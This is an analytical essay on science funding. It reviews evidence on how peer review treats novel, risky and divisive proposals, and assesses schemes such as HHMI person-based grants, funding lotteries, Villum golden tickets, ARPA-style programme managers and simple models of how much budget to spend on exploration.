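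Because data on rejected proposals were missing, Wang used papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large AI conference that publishes its reviews. The sample contained 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, many of which later appeared elsewhere. Wang simulated accepting 10% more papers each year, chose the extra papers by various rules, and compared their citations with those of papers drawn at random from the same rejected group.

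| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Gain over a random draw, in citation percentiles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Most disagreement | 1.9 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer far more favourable than the rest | −1.1 | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Choosing by average score clearly beat the random draw, while choosing by disagreement did not. Papers that only one reviewer favored did no better than randomly chosen ones, which is discouraging for schemes that let one reviewer overrule a panel. However, Wang could find later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers, and reviewing a finished paper differs from judging a plan. Wang also compared average citations and did not test how often each rule picked the extreme successes. In the earlier formula, the split proposal has worse ordinary results and makes up for them with rare discoveries.

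Scientists seem to want some disagreement among reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to rank sets of four real project abstracts for funding. Each abstract came with 30 invented review scores, and the experimenters varied their average and spread. The biomedical researchers would accept an average score 0.1 points worse on a nine-point scale in return for an increase of 1 in the variance, a standard measure of spread. Those who worked closest to a project's subject had the strongest preference for disagreement.

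This preference is fairly mild. If one proposal gets 7 out of 9 from all 30 of its reviewers, and another gets 9 from 15 reviewers and 1 from the other 15, their averages are 7 and 5. The split scores have a variance of about 16.6, which would offset about 1.7 points of the 2-point gap, assuming the researchers' trade-off between variance and average score holds for so extreme a split. They would still choose the proposal that everybody rated 7. Beyond their preference for a wide spread, they did not favor scores that fell into two opposed camps.

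When Carson and colleagues applied these preferences to several sets of review scores, about 5% of funding decisions changed, or 10% when they used the preferences of the closest experts. A second group of researchers chose a portfolio of projects and then revised it after a change in budget. They dropped projects that had divided the reviewers when the budget was cut, but added few such projects when it grew. The experiments show that many NIH grant-holders would choose differently from NIH, which averages reviewers' scores, but they provide no evidence that the researchers' choices would lead to better science.

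### How novel proposals fare

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment on novelty. The researchers helped run a real competition at an American medical school for research ideas on diseases of the hormone system. The organisers randomly assigned 15 of the 150 short proposals submitted to each of 142 senior and junior faculty members, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for "impact on disease care, patients, or research", without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

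Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. A librarian chose the keywords from a standard medical list. A little novelty raised scores, and only the most novel fifth of proposals did badly. A straight-line estimate, which misses this pattern, puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel, about the standard deviation of all the scores. An earlier draft, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), put the average drop at about seven places in a ranking of 150 for each standard deviation of novelty.

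The experiment assigned reviewers to proposals at random, so it is strong evidence that expertise made them harsher. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. The evidence about novelty is weaker, because novelty is a property of the proposal and couldn't be assigned at random. Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for other signs of quality, such as the applicant's publications, and had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. They argue that hidden differences in quality are unlikely to explain their result on novelty, but they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

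Franzoni and Veugelers bring together studies of larger funders.

| Funder | Sign of novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European Research Council, 2007–2013 | Applicant's earlier papers | Less likely to win, especially early in a career |
| Swiss programme for interdisciplinary research | Applicant's earlier papers | More likely to apply, less likely to win |
| French programmes for new areas | Applicant's earlier papers | More likely to apply, but no more likely to win |
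| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2012–2022 | The proposal itself | 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win |
| NIH renewals, 1980–2015 | Risk taken in the first grant | Renewal rate 4% to 9.5% lower |

The chapter's own table gives the French result as less likely to win. Most of these results agree, and some come from programmes meant for bold research. But the first three studies measured novelty by applicants' past papers, so some of the rejected proposals may have been conventional. Novel papers also tend to appear in less prestigious journals and collect citations slowly, so a panel that skims publication lists may mark down the applicants who wrote them without objecting to novelty itself. That can't be the whole explanation at the European Research Council, where the penalty also applied to highly cited applicants. Young applicants at top institutions escaped it, which suggests that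 reviewers tolerated unusual work from people they already trusted.

A rejection can also change what scientists do next. Early-career applicants who failed at the European Research Council afterwards published less work that was highly novel than those who succeeded. The researchers who studied them suspect that the rejected applicants were preparing safer proposals for the next round. If so, rejections can reduce the number of unusual proposals that scientists submit later.

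The Novo Nordisk study is the most useful for judging consensus, because it separates the reviewers' individual scores from the panel's decision. Reviewers working alone gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. Only after the panel met were novel proposals less likely to win than conventional ones with the same average score and budget. The gap is small relative to the overall success rate of 21.4%, lowering a novel proposal's chances by about 7% to 9%.

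This supports Stanley and Lehman's suspicion of consensus, but not their complaint about averages. Novel proposals would have fared better at this foundation if it had funded strictly by average score instead of letting the panel discuss them.

Journals seem more receptive to novelty than grant panels. *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022) describes a study by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 submitted to 47 journals in the physical sciences. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about less novel ones. Teplitskiy notes that novel ideas may still do badly earlier, when nobody knows whether they will work. Manuscripts also come from projects that were carried out, so the most unusual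 proposals may never have reached a journal.

### Noise, risk, novelty and deception

A panel can reject an unusual proposal for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Suppose one project is certain to produce a result worth 4, while another uses an unfamiliar method and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a result worth 40. Both have an expected value of 4. A panel with inconsistent judgment could choose either, depending on who attended. A panel that dislikes risk would understand the odds and choose the certain result. A panel that dislikes novelty would reject the unfamiliar method even if it were certain to work.

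Adding reviewers reduces noise but doesn't correct a dislike of risk or novelty that the reviewers share. A large funder has little reason to avoid risk, unlike an applicant whose job depends on a single project. If an agency backed 100 independent projects, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, it would expect ten successes, and the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 38,000. Franzoni and Veugelers point out that panels usually judge proposals one at a time, which prevents them from spreading risk this way.

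The stepping-stone argument predicts a different mistake, in which reviewers judge an unfamiliar project to be worth very little because they can't see how it could lead to a valuable result. They may judge it this way sincerely and unanimously. This is deception in Stanley and Lehman's sense, and it would persist even if scores were perfectly consistent and reviewers had no fear of failure. The argument does not predict noise, and it does not predict dislike of risk, because reviewers have to see a possible valuable result before they can discount it as unlikely.

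The stepping-stone argument predicts that very novel proposals will tend to score badly, since their connection to a recognised aim is often the hardest to see. The medical school experiment fits this prediction quite well, because its reviewers scored proposals by their expected impact on a disease. But reviewers who simply distrusted unfamiliar ideas would have given the same scores. Repeating the experiment with half the reviewers, chosen at random, scoring how interesting each proposal was instead of its expected impact would be one way to tell these explanations apart. If novel proposals did equally badly on both questions, asking about impact would not be the problem, and choosing by interest would not help.

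The journal results count against a general dislike of novelty. A finished paper shows that the method worked and makes it easier to see where the result might lead. Its better reception is therefore consistent with both dislike of risk and deception at the proposal stage.

Stanley and Lehman's remedy, a fund for proposals that divide reviewers, would also miss any stepping stone that reviewers unanimously overlook, because its scores would be low and close together. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers disagreed no more about highly novel proposals than about others, and Teplitskiy's group found the same for manuscripts. Risk may increase disagreement, however. Wang cites an experiment with 605 experienced reviewers in which scores were more widely spread when mock reviews described greater risk. On this evidence, the fund would be more likely to support risky projects than novel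 ones.

### Novelty and stepping stones

Most of these studies counted unusual combinations, either of keywords or of the journals a paper cites, and none measured whether a proposal was a stepping stone. A combination can be unusual because nobody has thought of it or because it leads nowhere. A survey of bacteria in hot springs combines ordinary subjects and might score low for novelty, but one such survey supplied the enzyme for copying DNA.

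Unusual combinations have some connection with later success. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a study in which papers that cited a new combination of journals were more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to get few or no citations. In a study by Brian Uzzi and colleagues, the most-cited papers relied mainly on conventional combinations, with a small number of unusual ones. The medical school's reviewers had a similar preference, rewarding a little novelty and penalising a lot of it, so some of the penalty may be sound judgement. Franzoni and Veugelers also cite British evidence that interdisciplinary teams were less likely to win engineering grants but tended to do better when they won, as one would expect if panels had held them to a higher standard.

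A measure of what other people later built would be closer to Stanley and Lehman's meaning. Sam Arts, Nicola Melluso and Reinhilde Veugelers have tried something like this for published papers, identifying the words and phrases each paper introduced and counting how many later papers reused them. A funder could apply the method to old grants and compare the results with the panel's scores, but it would struggle to include the proposals it had rejected. Boudreau and colleagues cite research suggesting that scientists abandon a third to a half of rejected projects, along with the lines of research they belonged to, which leaves no later papers to count.

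## Funding schemes that loosen the stated objective

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH for a grant to cover three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, which built on his earlier work, but all disliked the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. They thought the new DNA would almost never end up at its matching place in the genome. NIH gave him the money and urged him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. It worked within four years. The panel that renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice," and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the methods that grew out of the project.

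*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses Capecchi's story to introduce a study of how funding rules affect risk-taking. Capecchi later wrote that he would have lost his NIH funding if he had not obtained strong data in time. Some funders have changed their rules to make risky research safer to attempt or easier to get approved. They either no longer ask for a defined project, or still ask for one but no longer require a panel to agree on it.

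### Funding people instead of projects

The study concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation that says it funds "people, not projects". Its investigators stay at their universities, choose their own research and can change direction when something fails. In the 1990s, most were first appointed for five years. Those who failed a review kept some funding for another two years while they looked for other money. An ordinary NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a project with defined results.

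HHMI therefore does not ask reviewers whether a project serves a stated aim. It still relies on consensus, because a jury of eminent scientists chooses the investigators. Gustavo Manso's earlier theoretical model suggests why HHMI's terms might encourage exploration: people will try unfamiliar methods if early failure carries little penalty and later success is well rewarded. HHMI's reviews seem to have worked this way, since an investigator's publications made no clear difference to the outcome of the first review but did affect the second.

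Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH funding. The investigators were already more accomplished before their appointment, averaging 8.5 papers among the most-cited 1%, against 3.7 for the prize winners.

To make the comparison fairer, they estimated each scientist's probability p of becoming an investigator from publications, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and similar facts. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

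p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with an even chance of appointment counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Four investigators had records too strong for any prize winner to match, and 45 prize winners had almost no chance of appointment, so Azoulay and colleagues dropped all 49. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which cancels out fixed differences between people. The table converts their estimates into percentages.

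| Papers | HHMI gain, with weighting | HHMI gain, without weighting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 19% |
| Most-cited 25% | 31% | 24% |
| Most-cited 5% | 55% | 34% |
| Most-cited 1% | 97% | 44% |

The gains were largest among the most-cited papers, as one would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks. But the estimate of 97% is very imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 23% to more than 200%. The two groups had similar output for the first three years and diverged only in the fourth or fifth, so a funder who checked after three years would probably have concluded that the scheme made no difference.

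Azoulay and colleagues also found more failures. They counted a paper as a "flop" if it ranked lower for citations than everything its author had published before the appointment. HHMI investigators wrote 31% or 37% more flops, depending on the weighting. But they also wrote about 25% more papers, so the share of their papers that were flops rose only 4% to 9%, which is weak evidence of greater risk-taking. The subjects of their papers are slightly better evidence. The keywords of an investigator's earlier and later papers overlapped about 10% less than those of the prize winners, which suggests that the investigators moved into new areas.

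NIH panels gave HHMI investigators worse scores than the prize winners when they applied for ordinary grants. Between 2003 and 2008, the investigators averaged 178 and the prize winners 162, on a scale where lower is better. The panels may have disliked exploratory proposals, or the investigators may have written their applications with less care because they already had HHMI funding.

### What the HHMI comparison leaves open

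The study's main weakness is selection. Nintil, a blog that reviews the evidence on science funding, compares the problem to choosing fund managers by their last five years of returns. Some of the top performers are skilled and others have been lucky, and nobody can tell them apart until the lucky ones' returns fall. If the HHMI jury could pick out the skilled scientists, its investigators would have outperformed the prize winners under any funding rules. The jury knew more than Azoulay and colleagues did, since their model explains only about 16% of the variation in who became an investigator.

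Nintil prefers the lower estimate, 44%, because it considers the weighted estimate more vulnerable to earlier trends. But Azoulay and colleagues used the weights to correct for such trends, because the investigators had been doing unusually well just before their appointments. Neither method can correct for promise that a jury could see but a publication record doesn't show.

HHMI also gave its investigators more money, longer terms and detailed advice from leading scientists. They published no more papers per dollar than scientists funded by NIH. Even if HHMI caused the whole gain, we can't tell from the study how much of it came from dropping the stated project. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that the scheme would work as well on a larger scale, with less exceptional scientists and less time for advice.

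NIH has a similar scheme, the Pioneer Award, which gives scientists five years of funding based on their record and a short outline of their plans. Nintil describes an official evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, in which 94 experts rated 1,923 papers by the winners and several comparison groups. The experts rated the Pioneers' papers above those of similar scientists with ordinary grants, and the HHMI investigators' papers somewhat higher still. But a Pioneer Award costs about twice as much as an ordinary grant. When the evaluators drew random sets of ordinary grants with the same total cost, most sets produced more total citations than the Pioneers did. That would be a poor result for a funder who wants as many citations as possible, but not necessarily for one who wants a few exceptional papers.

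In an earlier evaluation of the Pioneers, about 80% of the unsuccessful applicants pursued at least part of their idea anyway, with other grants or no funding. Crediting the award with everything its winners discovered would therefore greatly exaggerate its effect.

Canada ran the largest experiment of this kind. It spent about 100 million Canadian dollars a year, a sixth of its health research agency's grant budget, on seven-year awards to people. It ended the scheme because of inequalities in who received the money. Nintil found no analysis of whether the scheme had produced better science.

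### Drawing lots among good proposals

Lotteries make a smaller change, because applicants still describe a project and its purpose. Under partial randomisation, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws the winners from those at random. The draw replaces only the final ranking, in which reviewers would otherwise favour the proposals whose value is easiest to see.

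How much a lottery helps an unusual proposal depends on where reviewers set the threshold for entering it. The British Academy reports that about 60% of proposals have passed the threshold in its lottery for small grants, and that 19% of applicants won in the 2025–26 round. If about 60% passed in that round too, a proposal that passed had about a 32% chance of winning. A proposal that only just passed would have had almost no chance if grants were awarded by score. A proposal like Capecchi's third project, which the whole panel thought would fail, would not have reached the draw.

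*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when funders draw lots, a proposal that every reviewer prefers can lose to one that barely passed. Funders can avoid this by accepting the best proposals outright and drawing lots only among those near the funding line, but then fewer unusual proposals benefit.

The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began its trial of partial randomisation in 2022 with grants of up to £10,000. Its *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32% more than in the preceding year. By April 2025 a round drew over 1,100 applications, up from about 600 before the lottery, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

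| Background | Share of applications, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 13% to 19% | 11% to 17% |
| Black or Black British | 3% to 4% | 2% to 3% |

The mix of award winners changed mostly because the mix of applicants did. The ratio of Asian and Asian British researchers' share of awards to their share of applications barely changed, from 0.85 (11 divided by 13) before the lottery to 0.89 afterwards. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, used two of the Academy's fellowship schemes as a comparison and estimated that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. Applicant numbers rose in every group they examined, but disproportionately among Asian and Asian British researchers. They suggest that a larger pool of applicants might also bring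 a greater variety of ideas, but they did not measure this.

The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain, introduced a more limited lottery in 2023. The council funds the top-rated proposals and draws lots among those in the next band. UKRI's *NERC 'Pushing the Frontiers'* compares four rounds under the new scheme with four under its predecessors, each set with about 605 applications. White applicants' success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of other applicants under the old schemes, and about 9 points higher under the new one.

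Nearly half of that improvement was luck, since UKRI calculated that an average draw would have left a gap of about 12 points. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant, and NERC had altered other parts of the scheme at the same time. UKRI also calculated that even a lottery among all the proposals NERC considered fundable could not have changed the gaps between groups much, because reviewers had already sorted the proposals by quality.

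### Whether lotteries save work

A lottery can spare reviewers from ranking proposals that are about equally good. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel discussing some unfunded applications for the fourth or fifth time. UKRI expects NERC's lottery to save panels time, and the director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the British Academy's grants, says using a lottery has reduced the burden on reviewers.

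But the Academy's lottery also brought in about 70% more applications. If reviewers have to read them all, their total work falls only when each application takes at least 41% less time than before. Deciding whether a proposal passes may well be that much quicker than ranking it, but the Academy has not published how many hours reviewers spend. Applicants could be worse off overall, since more of them now write proposals that win nothing.

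Drawing lots before peer review might save more. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German funding line that did this. In that study, the early draw was associated with a higher representation of women and lower estimated costs. An early draw is also closer to what the stepping-stone argument recommends, because reviewers can't remove unusual proposals before it, although they can still reject them afterwards.

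### Why nobody knows whether lotteries lead to better science

The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years was too short to see what research the grants produced. A proper test would take much longer. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) works through an example based on a British programme that tests medical treatments. Proposals good enough to fund would be randomly assigned to a lottery or the usual committee. Many years later, researchers would compare how much the two sets of projects had benefited patients.

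The size of the trial depends on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. If that difference is d standard deviations, and they want a 90% chance of detecting it, they need roughly

21 / d²

funded projects in each group. Stafford and colleagues chose 0.4, which they call a moderate effect, and arrived at 132 projects per group, or 264 in total. If one proposal in five wins funding, that takes 1,320 applications. A large funder with four panels might supply 180 a year, so allocating the grants alone would take 7.3 years. The results would arrive in about year 17 at the earliest.

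A lottery might easily have a smaller effect, since it changes the decision only for proposals that reviewers already considered fundable. If d is 0.1, the same calculation gives about 2,100 projects per group and 21,000 applications. This funder would need more than a century to receive that many applications. Several funders could run the trial together, but Stafford and colleagues list exceptional scientific advances among the hardest outcomes to study because they are rare and take a long time to recognise.

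Merle Jacob, who reviewed their paper, adds that funders can select only from the people who apply. This is a serious problem for the proposed trial. The clearest effect of the British Academy's lottery was to attract new applicants, and a trial that randomly assigns proposals after they arrive would miss any such benefit.

Funders can study a lottery's effect on diversity much more cheaply by simulating one. Stafford and colleagues suggest letting a committee make its usual decisions while a computer runs thousands of random draws from the same proposals. This can show how many women or young researchers a lottery would have chosen, but not what they would have discovered.

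### One reviewer's golden ticket

A golden ticket lets one reviewer secure a grant for a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. It is the closest of these schemes to the way Picbreeder's users published pictures. It applies the claim that differing individual judgements preserve more stepping stones than agreement does.

The Villum Foundation, a Danish charity, has used golden tickets since 2017 in the Villum Experiment, a programme for untested ideas in science and engineering. Its reason is very similar to Stanley and Lehman's. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment 2025*, panels that decide by consensus may exclude breakthrough ideas that seem "unripe, too risky and even naive at first glance". The foundation offers 1 to 2 million Danish kroner (roughly $150,000 to $300,000) for up to two years.

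According to the Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three members of a 21-person panel separately rate each proposal without knowing who wrote it. Each panel member can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every proposal that receives one. Staff and advisers look at CVs only at the end, to disqualify unsuitable applicants.

Each panel member has only one decisive vote. With 420 proposals, for example, each member would read 60, and at most 5% of the proposals could win this way. This limit may make the votes more informative than ordinary high marks. When Wang simulated rescuing papers that one reviewer had rated far above the rest, the papers did no better than a random draw. But those reviewers could give high marks to as many papers as they liked, whereas a Villum reviewer has to choose one. A fair test would compare the proposals that won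 only because of a decisive vote with those just below the funding line.

Researchers have studied the Villum Experiment, but they have not published a test of its golden ticket. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examines whether hiding names made funding fairer. An earlier version, *Does double-blind peer review effectively correct for gender disparities in research funding?*, covers more than 2,000 applications and reports that small differences between men and women can persist.

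The most relevant work comes from the Danish Centre for Studies in Research and Research Policy at Aarhus University. *A study of the influence of blind peer review* sets out the centre's plan to examine the research that the programme funds and its results. For the centre's *Experiential affordances of research grant conditions*, researchers interviewed 24 grant holders, who described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. Having just won money for unusual ideas may have inclined them to this view. Even if the centre finds that Villum's projects are more original than others, the golden ticket may not be the cause, because the foundation introduced it along with anonymous proposals, separate ratings and an advertised taste for risk.

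*Wildcard in the review panel*, a guide from CoARA, a coalition that promotes reform of research assessment, proposes golden tickets for funders who want to reduce bias against disadvantaged groups of applicants or certain kinds of proposal. A funder could reduce such bias without finding any more stepping stones.

### Programme managers with a mission

DARPA, the military research agency, still sets objectives but doesn't require expert reviewers to agree on what to fund. It hires specialists as programme managers for a few years. A manager proposes a technical goal, wins the agency's approval for a programme to reach it, and then chooses the teams. Outside experts may advise, but their average scores don't determine the choice. The manager checks each team against milestones and can move money away from one that falls behind.

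DARPA states its objectives more firmly than most funders. Since the 1970s it has used a list of questions from George Heilmeier, a former director. The first is what the researchers are trying to do, and the last is how the agency will test whether they have succeeded. If a strong version of the stepping-stone argument is right, DARPA's approach should be an unusually bad way to find anything new.

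The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, shows that a mission can produce a stepping stone to something other than its stated goal. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted to connect the computers that its researchers used in different places. By his later account, the agency's director gave him a million dollars for the idea in a conversation of about 20 minutes. The network was meant to let people share distant computers, but within a few years most of its traffic was electronic mail, which the plans had not emphasised. One successful project is not enough to judge how well the agency chooses what to fund.

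ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, provides more systematic evidence. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used its internal records to compare reviewers' scores with the projects its managers chose. The managers often departed from the ranking by average score and favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer rated them highly. In effect they used something like a golden ticket, although they were still pursuing a stated mission.

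Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger and colleagues later followed 25 start-up companies that ARPA-E had funded in 2010. These companies produced more patents than both rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. They did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than the other start-ups. ARPA-E may have helped the companies invent more, or its managers may have chosen companies that were already more inventive, which is the same selection problem as in the HHMI study. Patents are also a better measure of usable technology than of new scientific questions.

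HHMI has a jury agree on a person to fund and leaves the aim open, while an ARPA agency fixes the aim and relies on a manager's judgment rather than a jury's agreement. If stated aims were the main obstacle to discovery, HHMI should do well and the ARPA agencies badly, and if consensus were the main obstacle, the reverse should be true. The studies report good results for both, which gives some reason to doubt that either a stated aim or a need for consensus prevents discovery by itself. But both funders also pick exceptional applicants, so the results might have little to do with aims or consensus.

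Programme managers can also make deception less likely, because they can accept a team's explanation of why it has to solve another problem first. The risk returns if the manager applies the milestones mechanically, or if no one can explain how the useful result relates to the mission.

### NSF's X-Labs

In 2026 NSF announced X-Labs, a programme that will spend up to $1.5 billion over ten years on independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. NSF had previewed the programme in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs, and intended it for technical problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve on their own. The spending will average at most $150 million a year, less than 2% of NSF's budget of roughly $9 billion.

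Officials describe the programme as a break with conventional research funding, and in some ways it is. The teams will work outside traditional institutions, receive large awards for several years and aim for more than publications. But NSF chooses the topics and pays teams as they reach milestones. The first two topics are scientific instruments for sensing and imaging, and components that connect quantum systems. NSF wants the teams to advance early concepts or prototypes until private investors will fund further development.

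X-Labs is much closer to DARPA than to HHMI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promises the teams "autonomy" and "milestone-driven focus". They appear to have autonomy over how they reach a target, but much less over the choice of target. If a team found something interesting outside its topic, it could only follow it up if NSF revised the milestones or it found money elsewhere.

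This is less of a loss for undirected research because the first topic is instruments. A better microscope or sensor can be a modest objective for its builders and still lead to discoveries nobody planned, as the X-ray satellite of the 1970s did. If NSF lets other scientists use the new instruments freely, X-Labs could supply stepping stones to scientists whose work is unrelated to its targets.

### Changes in who wins and changes in what they find

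| Scheme | What it changes | Effect on who gets money | Effect on discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI | No fixed project | Favours scientists with outstanding records | More highly cited papers and some change of subject; selection and extra money may explain part of it |
| Lotteries | Chance replaces the final ranking | More applicants, with a more varied pool at the British Academy; small and uncertain change at NERC | Not measured |
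| Golden tickets | One reviewer can overrule the rest | Designed to admit proposals that others reject | No published comparison |
| ARPA-E | A manager decides, with a stated mission | More proposals that divided reviewers | More patents by start-ups; selection may explain part of it |
| X-Labs | Independent teams, with set topics and milestones | Directs money outside traditional institutions | Too new |

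The best evidence of a change in what scientists discover comes from HHMI, but its investigators also had more money and time. The strongest evidence for lotteries concerns applications, which matter to the stepping-stone argument only if the new applicants bring different ideas. Neither result supports moving most research money to work without a stated aim, but the HHMI result gives funders a reason to try a limited scheme and evaluate it properly.

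Lotteries could help with evaluation, because they create two similar groups by chance. In the British Academy's 2025–26 round, 244 applicants won. If about 60% passed the threshold, as in earlier rounds, about 500 others passed but lost the draw. Comparing winners with losers would show what a small grant achieves, without the selection problem in the HHMI study. It would not show whether a lottery chooses better research than a panel.

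A second draw among the winners would test the effect of stated aims more directly. Half would have to carry out their proposed projects, while the other half could work on anything with the same money for the same period. By the earlier formula, a funder would need 264 winners to have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference, only slightly more than the Academy funds in one such round. The results would still take years, and small grants might be too short for anyone to change direction. But such a trial would isolate the effect of the objective, which the HHMI comparison can't do.

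## How much of a research budget should go to exploration

Even if a trial showed that undirected grants work well, a funder would still not know how many to award. Loeb suggested a fifth of the budget, but only as an illustration. Economists treat the question as a trade-off between exploration (spending on options of unknown value) and exploitation (spending on the best known option). Exploration may find something better, but it uses time and money that would have produced results if spent on the known option.

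Researchers can explore while pursuing an objective, as when a laboratory that wants a malaria vaccine tries an untested kind. Most formal models of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation keep the goal fixed and vary only the routes to it, so they test Stanley and Lehman's case for variety more directly than their case against objectives.

### Ten teams and a deadline

Suppose a research team has a method that yields 1 unit of results a year. The team could instead spend a year looking for a better method. It would get no results that year, but it would have a 10% chance of finding a method that yields 3 units a year from then on. If it found nothing, it would go back to the old method.

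With T years left, a team that never explores produces T units. A team that explores first has T − 1 years left, and in each of them it can expect 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 units. Exploring is better if

1.2(T − 1) > T

which means that more than 6 years must remain.

Now suppose that ten teams share their results and send one of their number to explore. This still costs 1 unit. If the explorer succeeds, all ten teams gain 2 extra units a year, or 20 between them, and a one-in-ten chance of 20 is worth 2. Exploring therefore pays if

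2(T − 1) > 1

so 1.5 years is enough. In general, if n teams share results and the chance of success is p, exploring pays once more than 1 + 1/(2pn) years remain.

| Chance of success | 1 team | 10 teams sharing | 100 teams sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51 years | 6 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.1 | 6 years | 1.5 years | 1.05 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 1.02 years |

A large field that shares its results can justify long shots that would be foolish for a single laboratory. This advantage shrinks if results spread slowly. If the other nine teams need d years to adopt the new method, the ten-team threshold rises to 1.5 + 0.9d years, so a five-year delay brings it back to 6 years. A close deadline, like the one some AI safety researchers expect, matters most for small groups and for methods that others are slow to adopt.

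These thresholds show when the first explorer is worth sending, but a budget also depends on how much each additional explorer is worth. Suppose three years remain, and the first explorer is worth 4 units and costs 1. If each team's chance of success is independent, each further explorer is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, because an earlier one may already have succeeded. The tenth is still worth about 1.5 units, so all ten teams should explore. But if all ten would test the same idea, which either works for everyone or for no one, a second explorer adds nothing, so only one team should explore.

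The right share in this example can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%, depending on how much the explorers' chances overlap. Loeb's figure of 20% would suit ten teams with two separate ideas worth trying. By this reasoning, the share should vary by field, since some fields have many more untested ideas than others.

### Two methods for one molecule

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagines a community of chemists who want the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so every chemist uses X-rays. If building models was the only method that would have worked, the community never finds the structure, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

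Kitcher assumes that extra people help a method less and less. If n chemists work on it, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to effort. He also assumes, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods can't both succeed. With N chemists in all, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

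Kitcher then replaces these high-minded chemists with selfish ones who want only the prize for the discovery. Every chemist using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists use it. The table applies his formulas to ten chemists, with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.2.

| Share of a method's potential that one chemist achieves | Chance of success if all use the better method | If all want the prize | With the best split |
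|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (k = 1) | 60% | 77% (8 and 2 chemists) | 79% (6 and 4) |
| 39% (k = 0.5) | 60% | 67% (9 and 1) | 74% (6 and 4) |
| 26% (k = 0.3) | 57% | 57% (10 and 0) | 65% (7 and 3) |

When extra effort quickly improves a method's chances of success, ambitious chemists divide themselves between methods in nearly the best way without a planner. When it improves them slowly, a chemist who switches alone achieves too little to make the move worthwhile, so nobody switches, although the community would gain if three did. Kitcher finds a similar problem in large communities whose methods need a critical mass of people. He suggests that laboratory directors can solve it by moving a whole group at once. A funder could do the same by paying several teams to work on a neglected method.

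Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on the idea. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence favoured their opponents. A panel that ranked projects by the evidence for them would have put du Toit's near the bottom. This supports Stanley and Lehman's view that variety has a value that reviewers miss when they judge projects one at a time.

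The molecule is a stated objective, though, and the best split depends on how promising each method is for reaching it. Kitcher assumes the chemists know both methods and how likely each is to succeed. He defends this as an idealisation of the rough judgements scientists make about whether too many or too few people are working on a method. This idealisation is reasonable for two established techniques, but not for an ambitious objective, because nobody could yet list the methods for reaching it.

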